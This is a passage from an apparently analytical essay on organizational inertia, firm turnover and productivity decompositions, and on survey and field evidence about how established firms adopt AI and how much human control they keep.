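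Evidence on the timing of the risk is mixed. *Cascading Organizational Change* reports that in most studies the risk jumps when an organization changes and then declines, as the idea of a reset clock would suggest. However, its theorems imply that risk should rise for as long as the reorganization lasts. The paper explains the mismatch by noting that researchers usually record a single change without knowing whether it started a cascade or came in the middle of one. Dobrev and colleagues mention several studies in which the risk did not fall after the change. In those cases the new structure may have been worse than the old one.

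### What happened to organizations that changed

If the theory is right, older organizations should change their core less often, and organizations that do change it should fail more often.

Studies disagree about whether organizations become less likely to change as they age. Kelly and Amburgey found that older airlines were less likely to make two of the four strategic changes they tracked. They also describe two studies from Toronto, one of 389 voluntary organizations and one of 756 day care centres, in which core changes became more likely with age. They note that both kinds of organization were relatively young, so even the oldest organizations may not have become very resistant to change.

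Counting changes also gives a small adjustment the same weight as a complete overhaul. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos, 2015) instead measures speed, the distance an organization moves between two positions divided by the time taken. Using patent citations to determine firms' positions, the paper finds that older firms moved more slowly. This is good evidence about the direction of firms' research, but not about who makes their decisions.

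Dobrev and colleagues' data on failure are unusually complete, covering all 2,197 American carmakers known to have operated between 1885 and 1981, but leaving out the years of the Second World War. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded or left the industry, but not if another firm bought it. They recorded a core change whenever the midpoint of a firm's range of engine power moved from one year to the next. They also accounted for how broad that range was and how close it was to the range of the four largest carmakers, which helps to separate the risk of moving from the merits of the new position.

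On average, changing made no statistically significant difference to the risk of failure, but it raised the risk for firms that made between six and roughly a million cars a year. The effect was largest at about 2,600 cars a year, where changing multiplied the risk by about 1.7. The increase up to that size fits the theory of cascades, because larger firms have more people and units to realign. The very largest firms probably have enough money to absorb the disruption.

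A broad product range reduced the risk. A firm making 2,600 cars a year faced no extra risk if its engines spanned at least 67 horsepower, but the average span was only 13. Experience with change also seems to have helped, since each earlier change lowered the risk by about 3%.

Probably not all of these were core changes. The midpoint moved in 52% of the yearly observations, while core features are supposed to be ones that organizations rarely manage to change. Many of the moves were probably routine updates to a model, in which case the study may understate the danger of the rarer changes that the theory is about.

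Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985, a period that included a major shock to the industry. Until October 1978, a federal board controlled which airlines could enter the American market and what they could charge. Congress then removed those controls. Of the 136 airlines, 62 failed during the study. Broadening or narrowing what an airline carried (passengers, mail, parcels or freight) had no significant effect on failure, and neither did broadening or narrowing the set of businesses that its parent company owned.

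Kelly and Amburgey's other main result was that airlines became less likely to make some of these changes after deregulation. They count this against inertia theory, because they took the theory to predict more change when the environment changes. But firms that carry on as before despite such a change could also be an example of inertia. The airlines may also have been changing in ways the study did not record. Kelly and Amburgey themselves mention the switch to hub-and-spoke routes, new labour agreements and frequent-flyer programs, which seem at least as important as whether an airline carried mail.

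Kelly and Amburgey summarize two earlier studies with mixed results. Among voluntary organizations, changing the service area or sponsor raised the risk of failure, but changing goals or structure did not. Replacing the chief executive, which the researchers considered a peripheral change, lowered the risk. Among California savings and loan associations, three core changes raised the risk and five had no effect. Across these two studies and the airline study, five of the 16 core changes raised the risk. Dobrev and colleagues cite a broader review by Carroll and Hannan, in which most studies found core change to be dangerous, but Carroll and Hannan are among the theory's main proponents.

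One possible explanation for the disagreement is that small studies can miss real effects. Kelly and Amburgey found no significant effect on failure from changes that narrowed the parent company's businesses. However, only ten of the airlines' changes were of this kind, and the estimated effect was large but too uncertain to tell whether they affected failure (0.72, with a standard error of 0.56).

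The results may also differ because of how the researchers counted changes. Kelly and Amburgey used the total number of changes an airline had made so far, and they suggest that experienced airlines had learned to handle change routinely. The results for carmakers support this. For most mid-sized carmakers, the latest change was dangerous but past changes were protective. A running total would combine these two effects, which could cancel out.

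Firms also choose when to change, and a firm in trouble has more reason to try something new. If it then fails, the change may get the blame for earlier problems. Dobrev and colleagues re-estimated their results with a correction for which firms chose to change, and the pattern by size stayed broadly the same. The correction relies on its model being right, but the result makes this explanation less likely for the carmakers.

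Central parts of the theory, such as long cascades of change and damaging disruption, seem to hold for mid-sized firms with a narrow range and little experience with change. The evidence does not support a general rule that changing an organization's core is deadly.

### How much managers can redirect

Critics of inertia theory argue that managers do change the direction of their firms. A rival approach, dynamic capabilities, emphasizes that organizations choose their strategies in response to their environment. *Organizational Ecology* traces this approach to a 1997 paper by Teece and co-authors. Kelly and Amburgey also concluded that managers have more discretion than ecologists usually assume.

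The carmakers provide some of the best evidence for this view, even though the study started from inertia theory. Firms were about half as likely to move their midpoint in years when the range of the four largest carmakers did not move. So they did respond to the market fairly quickly.

But some of the change was habit. A carmaker with 17 earlier changes was about twice as likely to change again as one with none, and more than four times as likely when the market was stable and firms had less reason to change. The airlines also tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before. Kelly and Amburgey call this momentum, and conclude that a firm's history constrains its managers even when the firm is changing. A company that has automated one department after another may therefore find it easier to automate the next one than to do anything else.

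The result for the largest carmakers may matter most for premise 1. An industry might have one firm that makes two million cars a year and 100 firms that make 2,600 each. If they all reorganized at once, the small firms would face 1.7 times their usual risk of failure, while the large firm, which makes 88% of the cars, would face no added risk. Counting firms would mostly show selection, but weighting them by output, which seems right for measuring influence over the economy, would mostly show adaptation.

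The evidence that size protects the very largest firms is fairly weak. Few carmakers ever made a million cars a year, and the downward bend in the estimated curve is barely statistically significant. It falls just short of significance after correcting for which firms chose to change. Still, if the bend is real, inertia could be strong in most firms and yet do little to stop the move to AI from happening inside existing firms, because the exceptions produce most of the output.

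## Founding, failure and how much industries change through turnover

Slow change in old firms supports premise 1 only if new firms can replace them, but many founders run out of money before they find enough customers and staff. Turnover is the entry of new organizations and the exit of old ones. How much it changes an industry depends on how many people start new organizations, which of these survive, and how much the survivors differ from the organizations they replace.

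### The early years

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described the liability of newness in 1965, and most of the later studies that Singh and Lumsden review support it. But age may not be why new organizations fail more often, because most of them are also small. Small organizations find it harder to raise capital, are burdened more by government rules, and can't offer staff the long careers that large employers can. Researchers call these disadvantages the liability of smallness.

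In some populations, an organization's risk of failure starts low, rises, and then declines, a pattern called the liability of adolescence. New organizations begin with some money and goodwill, and can survive on these for a while even if the business is bad. A start-up with two years of funding may look safe for two years whatever its prospects.

Risk can also appear to fall with age even when no organization is getting safer. Suppose half of all new firms are weak, with a 20% chance of failing each year, and half are strong, with a 2% chance. In the first year, 11% of them fail. Ten years later, only about 4% of the remaining firms fail that year, because most of the weak ones have already gone.

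Factory records suggest that weak new plants tend to close and that the survivors improve. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, studied American plants that opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, those that would close by 1987 produced about 17% less per hour of work than established plants that stayed open. The new plants that survived were about 6% behind in 1977 and less than 2% behind ten years later. On a broader productivity measure that also counts materials and capital, the survivors' early lead over the plants that closed was not statistically significant, but their later improvement was clear. Early failures among firms built around AI would therefore be poor evidence of how the survivors will do.

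### What firms keep from their founding

Stinchcombe also proposed that organizations keep features of the period in which they began, an idea now known as imprinting. Suppose a law firm opens when AI systems make enough mistakes that a lawyer has to check every clause. It may build its prices, insurance and promotions around that check, and keep them after the systems improve. A firm that opens five years later might never hire lawyers to do the checking. Average human control in the industry would then depend partly on when the surviving firms started.

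Singh and Lumsden find strong evidence that conditions at founding affect how likely an organization is to die later. One explanation is that organizations founded in a crowded market never have the spare resources to develop good routines, which leaves them weaker at every age. They may also settle for customers nobody else wanted and then become committed to serving them. This is evidence that founding conditions have lasting effects, but not that firms preserve a particular way of dividing decisions between people and machines. Singh and Lumsden say that the process of imprinting needs more study.

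### Density dependence

The number of organizations of a given form, which organizational ecologists call density, affects how many more are founded. In 1986 Hannan proposed that it does so in two opposing ways. When a form is rare, each new organization makes it more familiar and acceptable, and customers, lenders and potential staff stop needing it explained. This growing legitimacy raises the founding rate and lowers the death rate. But each new organization also competes for the same customers and staff. Once there are many of them, competition outweighs any further gain in legitimacy, so the founding rate falls and the death rate rises.

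A simple equation for the founding rate is:

λ(N) = exp(αN + βN²), with α > 0 and β < 0

N is the number of organizations, and λ(N) is the founding rate as a multiple of what it would be with none. The αN part represents legitimacy. The βN² part represents competition, and because it contains a square, it matters little at first and a great deal later. The founding rate is highest where the exponent stops rising, which is where its slope, α + 2βN, equals zero. Solving for N gives the peak:

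N = −α/2β

The death rate has the same form with the signs reversed, so it falls to a minimum and then rises.

In a made-up population with α = 0.02 and β = −0.00005, foundings peak at 200 organizations. The corresponding values for deaths are −0.01 and 0.000025.

| Number of organizations | Founding rate (multiple of starting rate) | Death rate per organization (multiple of starting rate) |
|---|---|---|
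| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 3.5 |

If the starting rates are two foundings a year and a 10% annual chance of death, the population takes about 56 years to reach 100 organizations and about 15 more to reach 200. It keeps growing for a while after the founding rate peaks, because foundings still outnumber deaths, and stops at around 272 organizations, where the two balance.

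Singh and Lumsden consider the evidence for this pattern strong, especially from studies designed to test it in labour unions and breweries. But among early telephone companies, greater density raised the death rate from the start, and studies of voluntary social service organizations and California wineries also gave results that don't fit. Carroll and Hannan replied that some of these studies lacked data on the population's early years, when legitimacy should matter most. Singh and Lumsden only partly accept this, because some of the telephone data do go back to the early years, and missing early data can't explain why competition didn't have the predicted effect in some of the later data.

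Another weakness is that N gives equal weight to a giant organization and a two-person office. Some researchers weight organizations by size instead, but then the results for density depend heavily on the model's details.

The model predicts that the number of AI-native firms, meaning firms built around AI from their founding, will grow slowly at first, then rapidly as many are founded, then level off when about as many close each year as open. The dates depend on α and β, which nobody can know in advance for a new kind of firm. AI-native firms may start with some legitimacy because customers already know AI from established companies' products, which would shorten the slow phase.

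The equations don't predict a shakeout, in which the number of firms falls well below its peak. One could still happen, for example if firms founded in the crowded years stay weaker than the rest, but it wouldn't show that the form had failed. *Organizational Ecology* cites a count of more than 200 American car companies in 1910. Three firms later came to dominate, but the industry survived. A rush of foundings also wouldn't show that AI-native firms were displacing anyone. The equation covers only competition among organizations of the same form, while premise 1 requires AI-native firms to take business from established ones. The model can include this by letting the number of AI-native firms affect the death rate of older firms. The size of that effect has to be estimated from data.

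### How much turnover there is

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected to organizational ecology, arguing that the organizations that matter are large and rarely die. *Organizational Ecology* answers with figures for large companies. Only 53.6% of the firms on the 1955 Fortune 500, a list of the biggest American companies, were still there in the same form in 1975. But a firm can also drop off the list by merging or by growing more slowly than others, so fewer than the other 46.4% died.

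Colleges are a better counterexample, since Perrow had said society doesn't let schools go out of business. In 16 American states, 412 of the 516 colleges founded between the years before the Civil War and 1927 had closed by 1927. All of those in Arkansas closed, and so did 58% of those in New York.

A population of organizations can have high turnover and change little. In 1983 California had about 1,600 private institutions offering education after high school, and roughly one opened and one closed every day. If the new ones taught the same courses in the same way as those that closed, the average institution didn't change. Researchers have to compare entrants with the organizations that left to find out how much turnover contributed to a change.

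Studies of how much industries change through turnover have mainly measured productivity. They have no comparable long record for human control, so the figures below are a baseline by analogy. Productivity and human control can change independently, as when a factory hands decisions to software without becoming more productive.

### Manufacturing

Foster and colleagues used census records of American manufacturing plants to break down productivity growth between 1977 and 1987. They used two of the decomposition methods described earlier, one with 1977 as its baseline and one with the average of 1977 and 1987. On the broad measure, productivity rose by about 10% in the average industry.

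| Source of productivity growth | First-year baseline | Average of both years |
|---|---|---|
| Change inside surviving plants | 48% | 65% |
| Output shifting between surviving plants | −8% | 10% |
| Overlap of the two | 34% | (not separate) |
| Plants opening and closing | 26% | 25% |

Plants that opened or closed therefore account for about a quarter of the growth by either method. This is slightly more than their share of output. Plants that closed had made 22% of output in 1977, and plants that opened made 21% in 1987. Turnover was thus replacing worse plants with better ones.

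The adaptation share is less certain, and whether it is above or below one half depends on the method. The difference comes from plants that became more productive and gained market share at the same time. Some of these joint gains may be errors in the data. If a plant reports too much output one year, it will look both larger and more productive than it was. The averaging method reduces this problem, but it also counts some of the real shift between plants as change within them.

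An existing company can open a new plant, so the quarter that came from plants opening and closing is not the share that came from companies starting and failing.

### Shops and petrol stations

In retail, the difference between a site and a company is very large. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that virtually all labour productivity growth in that decade came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. At first sight, this is the strongest historical support for premise 1.

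Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, extended the record to 2017 with a slightly different definition of retail. They also separated the new stores of existing firms from the stores of new firms. Their results, converted to shares of each decade's growth, are:

| Source of labour productivity growth | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
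|---|---|---|---|
| Stores open throughout the decade | 20% | 42% | 43% |
| New stores of existing firms | 43% | 40% | 25% |
| New firms | 10% | 4% | −8% |
| Firms that closed | 24% | 11% | 37% |
| Stores closed by surviving firms | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Store openings and closings accounted for 80% of productivity growth in the first decade, but new firms accounted for only 10%. In the last decade, new firms slightly reduced productivity growth because they were less productive than the average store had been at the start. Most of the apparent entry was national chains opening more stores, and their share of all stores rose from 18% in 1987 to 31% in 2017.

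A chain that opens 500 stores like the ones it already has is growing without changing, so its growth is selection among firms rather than adaptation. Retail changed largely through selection, but the winners were mostly existing companies, and founders played a small part.

The petrol companies that Usher and Evans studied copied their more successful stations, which shows how the two processes can contribute to each other. A company with many sites can in effect run experiments, let some fail, and adapt without putting itself at risk. A company like this that faced AI-native competitors might open an AI-run branch and, if it did well, copy it before any newcomer had grown large.

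### The whole economy

In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) estimated the sources of growth for nearly all American private business outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They could not observe innovations directly, so they inferred them from changes in each firm's employment.

They reason that if all growth came from creative destruction, in which one firm takes over another's product by making a better version, firms would grow and shrink in large jumps as they won or lost whole products. Big firms would almost never close, because they would have to lose every product at once. In the data, small changes in employment are common, and about 6% of large firms close each year compared with about 8% of small ones. Both facts suggest that much of the growth came from firms steadily improving their own products.

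They put creative destruction at around a quarter of growth, with most of the rest coming from established firms' improvements to their own products. From their estimates one can also work out who improved a typical existing product over a five-year period:

| Who improved the product | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that already made it | 69% | 71% | 77% |
| Another established firm | 9% | 14% | 7% |
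| A firm less than five years old | 22% | 15% | 16% |

These figures depend on the model used to produce them. In the best-fitting version, a new firm takes over every product that no established firm improved, which can't be literally true. The model also treats a new Walmart store much like a new product, so it counts some of the expansion of chains as innovation by established firms. Still, the data include services, which most earlier studies left out. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the model's finer details, because new firms employed a modest share of workers and would have needed to be extraordinarily innovative to account for most of the growth.

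### Why the shares differ

How much change a study attributes to turnover depends heavily on the period it covers. Foster and colleagues compare studies in which American plants that opened within the past year had 1% of employment, while those that opened within the past ten years had 26%. A longer period also gives weak newcomers time to close and the others time to learn. A ten-year comparison counts what a new plant learned after opening as part of the effect of entry, while a series of annual comparisons would count most of that learning as change inside surviving plants. A study that follows firms for only two or three years after they adopt AI will therefore tend to find adaptation, even if turnover would account for much more of the change over a decade.

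Recessions have the opposite effect. With the averaging method, change inside surviving plants accounted for about 80% of manufacturing growth during recoveries, but only about 50% during downturns, when weaker plants shrank or closed. If a recession coincided with the spread of AI, turnover would probably look more important for reasons largely unrelated to AI.

Industries also differ in how easily existing plants can adopt new technology. At one extreme, economists have modeled technology that works only in new plants, so all the growth has to come through entry and exit. At the other, they have modeled technology that old plants can install, so growth can happen inside them, although they may need fewer workers or different ones.

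Electrification had elements of both. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. With electricity, each machine could have its own motor, but the owner had to rearrange the factory to get the full benefit, and it was easier to design a new building than to convert an old one. That favoured new plants but not necessarily new companies, since an existing manufacturer could put up the building. We therefore can't tell from the history of factory design alone what share of the change came from turnover among firms.

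Steel is better documented. In the 1970s and 1980s, American production shifted from large integrated mills, which make steel from iron ore, towards mini-mills, which mostly melt scrap. Mini-mills were a new organizational design as well as a new technology, and many plants opened and closed. Yet using the first-year method, Foster and colleagues attribute 93% of the industry's growth in output per hour between 1977 and 1987 to change inside surviving plants. Many old mills had retooled and cut their workforces. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985.

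Computers seem to have helped large existing firms more than founders, at least in retail. National chains adopted barcodes, self-checkout machines and logistics software as they expanded. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that new firms played a smaller role in the two decades after 1993 than in the decade before. Trade, regulation and finance also changed in those years, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of computers.

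Firms can also adopt a technology without gaining much from it. Grocery stores were among the first to use barcodes and self-checkout, but Smith and colleagues find that their productivity barely grew between 1987 and 2017. Foster and colleagues cite similar evidence that factories with advanced technologies tended to be highly productive, but that adoption was only weakly related to how much their productivity rose. Factories that were already productive may have been more likely to buy the equipment. If the same is true of AI, firms that use it could outgrow their rivals without AI being the reason.

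On this evidence, premise 1 is doubtful if it means that newly founded firms bring about most of the change. It is more plausible if it includes the growth of existing firms that already work in the new way, as happened with retail chains. But then some established firms must have switched to the new way of working or started out with it, and they must expand faster than other firms can copy them.

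## How well established firms adapt to AI

An established firm that wants to catch up with a more automated rival has to change how it works. AI could make this harder or easier than earlier technologies did.

Established firms could find it harder to adapt to AI than to earlier technologies because their environment is changing faster, and whether a firm adapts too slowly depends on that pace. A bank can put a chatbot on its website in weeks without disturbing anything important. But to profit from software that can assess loans, it may have to change who approves them, what its loan officers do and how it justifies a refusal to regulators.

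AI could make it easier for established firms to adapt, because software takes less time to change than people do. Retraining 500 loan officers might take a year, and some would object or leave. A bank whose AI agents handle applications could give every agent a new procedure in an afternoon. In Hannan and colleagues' model of cascading change, each unit would then need less time to adjust, but the same number of units would have to adjust.

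A bank can reconfigure AI agents quickly only after it has moved work to them. That first move could be slow and expensive even if every later change were cheap.

### How many firms use AI

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI differ by a factor of almost four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a supplement to a US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia over the same period and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

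Part of the difference comes from firm size, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers. About 90% of the firms that answer the Census survey have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the American part of the executives' survey. The American part also weights firms by employment, and by that measure 78% of workers were at firms that used AI.

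Allen thinks these differences in who was counted are probably the main reason for the gap. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with 78%. Much of the rest may come from what people count as using AI, and from who answers. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and regular respondents may still assume the question is about substantial use. About one in ten respondents say they don't know. Executives probably know more about their firms, but they may feel pressure to say they use AI.

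The Census figure has since risen to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Bureau's data. The figure from Ramp, a business payments company, is higher. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses in its records paid for an AI product, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Ramp's records cover only its own customers, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that they miss free tools and AI features inside other software.

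| What the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| American workers who use generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
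| American firms using AI | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | Sept 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |

The increase was fastest among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Census results over six surveys at a time. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. In October, the share was 23.3% among firms with fewer than five employees. Later figures may not be comparable, because on October 19 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

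Very few companies reach 250 employees within a year of their founding, so nearly all of the rise in AI use among large firms must come from existing firms adapting. This adaptation also seems fairly deliberate. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government study reported by TechInformed. But *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 52.7% of businesses in a 2026 Statistics Canada survey had no plans to use AI.

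A firm can adopt AI without adapting to it, so the current level of adoption doesn't by itself undermine premise 1. A company that gives its marketing staff a writing tool counts as an adopter, as does a bank that lets software refuse loans, and most adoption is more like the writing tool. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found similarly limited use among workers. People use generative AI in a wide range of occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers use it.

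AI's effects on firms have been small so far. About nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that when the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

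These answers date from around the start of 2026. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Executives may overestimate the gains, though. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs, who thought on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The changes in revenue and staffing that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only about 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the sector. Part of the gap may be due to revenue that will arrive later.

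### What AI did to American factories

The surveys provide little evidence about what happens when an old business puts AI into its core work. McElheran, Yang and colleagues studied this in manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using two Census Bureau datasets. One covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, with an average age of 29 years and about 170 workers each. The other follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and then to 2021.

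All of this happened before ChatGPT, when AI in these factories meant systems such as cameras that spot defects or software that predicts when a machine will break down. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021.

McElheran and colleagues scored each plant by how many kinds of AI it used and in how many functions. Among otherwise similar plants, those that scored one standard deviation higher produced 1.33% less from the same labour and capital. But well-managed plants may be more likely to use AI, in which case their good management would hide some of the harm.

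To get round this, they used an instrument, which is something that affects AI use but should have no other effect on productivity. The survey had asked plant managers what held back their use of AI, and about 12% named a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers did not name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and they produced about 6% less per worker. If AI use is the only reason for that 6%, dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of a full standard deviation. In natural logarithms:

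−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

This is a 54% loss of output per worker. After also accounting for each plant's capital, the estimated loss of productivity is about 44%.

This figure is much larger than 1.33% mainly because it describes different plants. The 1.33% is an average over the whole sample, while the larger figure applies to the roughly 3% of plants that used a lot of AI only because they had the expertise. They tended to belong to companies with several plants, but they had digitized less of their information than most and were less likely to share a site with headquarters. They therefore probably had poor data for training AI systems and little help from managers there. Errors in measuring AI use also push the simple comparison towards zero, and the instrument corrects for that.

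The method also multiplies any flaw in the instrument by 12, since it divides by 0.083. If half of the 6% gap had some other cause, the estimated loss of output per worker would be 32% instead of 54%. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in single-plant firms and in workshops that make small custom orders, two groups where expertise did not lead to more AI use. Neither group had a significant productivity gap, as one would expect if AI use caused the gap elsewhere. This makes it more believable that AI caused losses, but the 44% figure is still very uncertain.

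They used their other data set to compare each firm with its own past. Between 2012 and 2017, productivity fell by about 2% for each standard deviation of AI use. A loss of 1% or 2% therefore seems a better estimate for a typical manufacturer than 44%, although measurement error may make the smaller figures somewhat too low.

Plants that used more AI also held more unfinished goods, installed more robots and employed fewer people, which suggests that they were going through a costly reorganization. Economists call the expected pattern a J-curve, in which productivity falls at first and later rises above where it started. Firms that used more AI in 2017 did grow faster over the next four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. However, these figures include only firms still operating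 in 2021. If adopting AI drove some firms out of business, the survivors' growth makes adoption look safer than it was.

Age made a large difference. From the published estimates one can work out the effect of one standard deviation more AI use on firms of different ages:

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra revenue growth, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% |
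| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% |

The first effect is a gain for firms younger than about 13 years and a loss for older ones. This calculation assumes that the effect varies smoothly with the logarithm of age, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a 50-year-old firm seems to have had the deepest dip and no upturn by 2021.

### Why older plants lost more

McElheran and colleagues then looked at what changed inside plants at least 25 years old, where the estimate using the instrument was a 68% productivity loss. In younger plants, the estimated effect was small and not statistically significant. They found that AI led the older plants to drop structured management practices, such as setting production targets and regularly reviewing performance. Based on earlier estimates of these practices' effect on productivity, dropping them would lower it by about 32%,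 which McElheran and colleagues describe as roughly half of the total loss.

That share depends on which causes are counted first. If the lost practices come first, they cut productivity by 32%, from 100 to 68, and other causes must then remove 53% of what remains to bring it down to 32. If the other causes come first, they cut productivity from 100 to about 47, and the lost practices explain only the last 15 points, less than a quarter of the total loss. On a logarithmic scale the order doesn't matter, and the lost practices account for about a third of the loss.

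Older plants mainly dropped practices that involved ordinary workers. Fewer staff outside management reviewed performance figures, and fewer knew the production targets. These practices had helped managers learn what people on the factory floor knew. If the estimates are right, AI reduced workers' role in running older plants, and this loss of human control was part of why productivity fell, at least at first.

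Large companies had some protection because a plant produced more per worker when other plants in the same company used AI. A company could therefore take losses at one site and benefit at the others. The estimated benefit is about 40%, but the estimate relies on the same kind of instrument and is just as uncertain.

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied a different group of firms, 2,600 listed American companies with patents, from 2011 to 2021. They found that AI raised adopters' productivity by 8.87% on average. Many of these companies were well established too, so age alone doesn't prevent a firm from gaining. They were also larger and more inventive than a typical manufacturer, and probably had more engineers who could make the systems work. The two studies may also measure different things. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their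 Economic Impact*, warns that some data sets record the invention of AI and others its use, which can lead to different conclusions.

Generative AI might cause a shallower dip. A language model is already trained, so a firm with poor records can start using it immediately, without moving any machines. But an insurer that stopped holding weekly case reviews because software now summarized the claims could lose knowledge much as the factories did.

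### What startups show about older firms

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a field experiment with generative AI on 515 fast-growing startups around the world. Every startup received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business topics.

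The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, especially in product development and strategy. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for staff did not change. Kim and colleagues conclude that working out where AI is useful, which they call the mapping problem, is itself a major obstacle.

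The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a typical startup gained much less than the average suggests. The program lasted only about ten weeks, and early revenue may not last. In *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the full paper, thinkingaides adds that the experiment did not measure errors or the quality of the work. For example, one startup replaced its part-time designer with AI, but the experiment did not measure whether the design work got worse. thinkingaides also notes that Kim and colleagues doubt whether the results would carry over to established firms.

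Part of the result may carry over to established firms. Technically trained founders gained no more than others, which suggests that founders had lacked information rather than technical skill. An old firm can get that information cheaply by hiring consultants, recruiting a manager from a rival or reading about what others did. Old firms may need it more than startups do, since their staff have spent years learning to see the work as it is currently organized. If ignorance is holding them back, they could catch up quickly once good examples become well known.

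But a startup can act on a good example almost immediately. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup in the experiment that rebuilt its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection as a sequence of AI modules. An established competitor that read the same case study would already have people in those jobs, customers who know the dispatcher by name, and accounts that its auditors understand. It would have to keep serving those customers during the switch. An established firm therefore has to deal with both the problem of finding out what to do, which the experiment isolates, and the difficulty of doing it, which is mostly what the older factories show.

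### Managers who protect their own roles

Even when a firm knows what to do and can afford it, the person who has to approve the change may lose by it. Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School discuss this problem in a 2026 working paper, which is summarized in *The Manager's AI Dilemma* from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. A purchasing manager might delay a tool that demonstrably cuts costs, because a central team would take over the decisions that had given the manager influence. Other managers might keep their titles but spend their days monitoring software instead of making decisions, or lose control of staff and budgets.

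Such managers rarely need to refuse openly. Narayandas and Zhang describe "symbolic adoption", in which a team praises the new system but makes sure nothing important changes. Such a firm would still report in surveys that it uses AI, so resistance could partly explain why adoption is widespread but its effects are small.

This is a theory about why managers resist, and the summary gives no measure of how often they do. Surveys are poorly suited to finding out. Among finance chiefs whose firms had not invested in AI, 42% said the technology was too immature, the most common reason, and 36% said their workforce wasn't trained to use it. Some were surely right, but a manager worried about losing influence might say the same things. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms with older directors used AI less, which could reflect resistance, unfamiliarity or the kinds of business that older directors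 tend to run.

People with no position in a hierarchy to protect can also be reluctant to hand over work. *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarizes a study of 199 startup founders by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning. The amount founders delegated to AI depended as much on their willingness to let go of the work as on how capable they thought the AI was. Managers may therefore not hand over decisions just because models improve.

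Narayandas and Zhang recommend making it safe for managers to approve AI systems by giving them new responsibilities, a credible path to another role and the right to override the system. Override rights could preserve human control if managers have the time and knowledge to use them. But if the rights are mainly meant to reassure managers about approving the system, managers may seldom use them. Managers who openly resist the system preserve more control in the short run, but they leave the firm vulnerable to competitors without such managers.

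### Which firms find it easier

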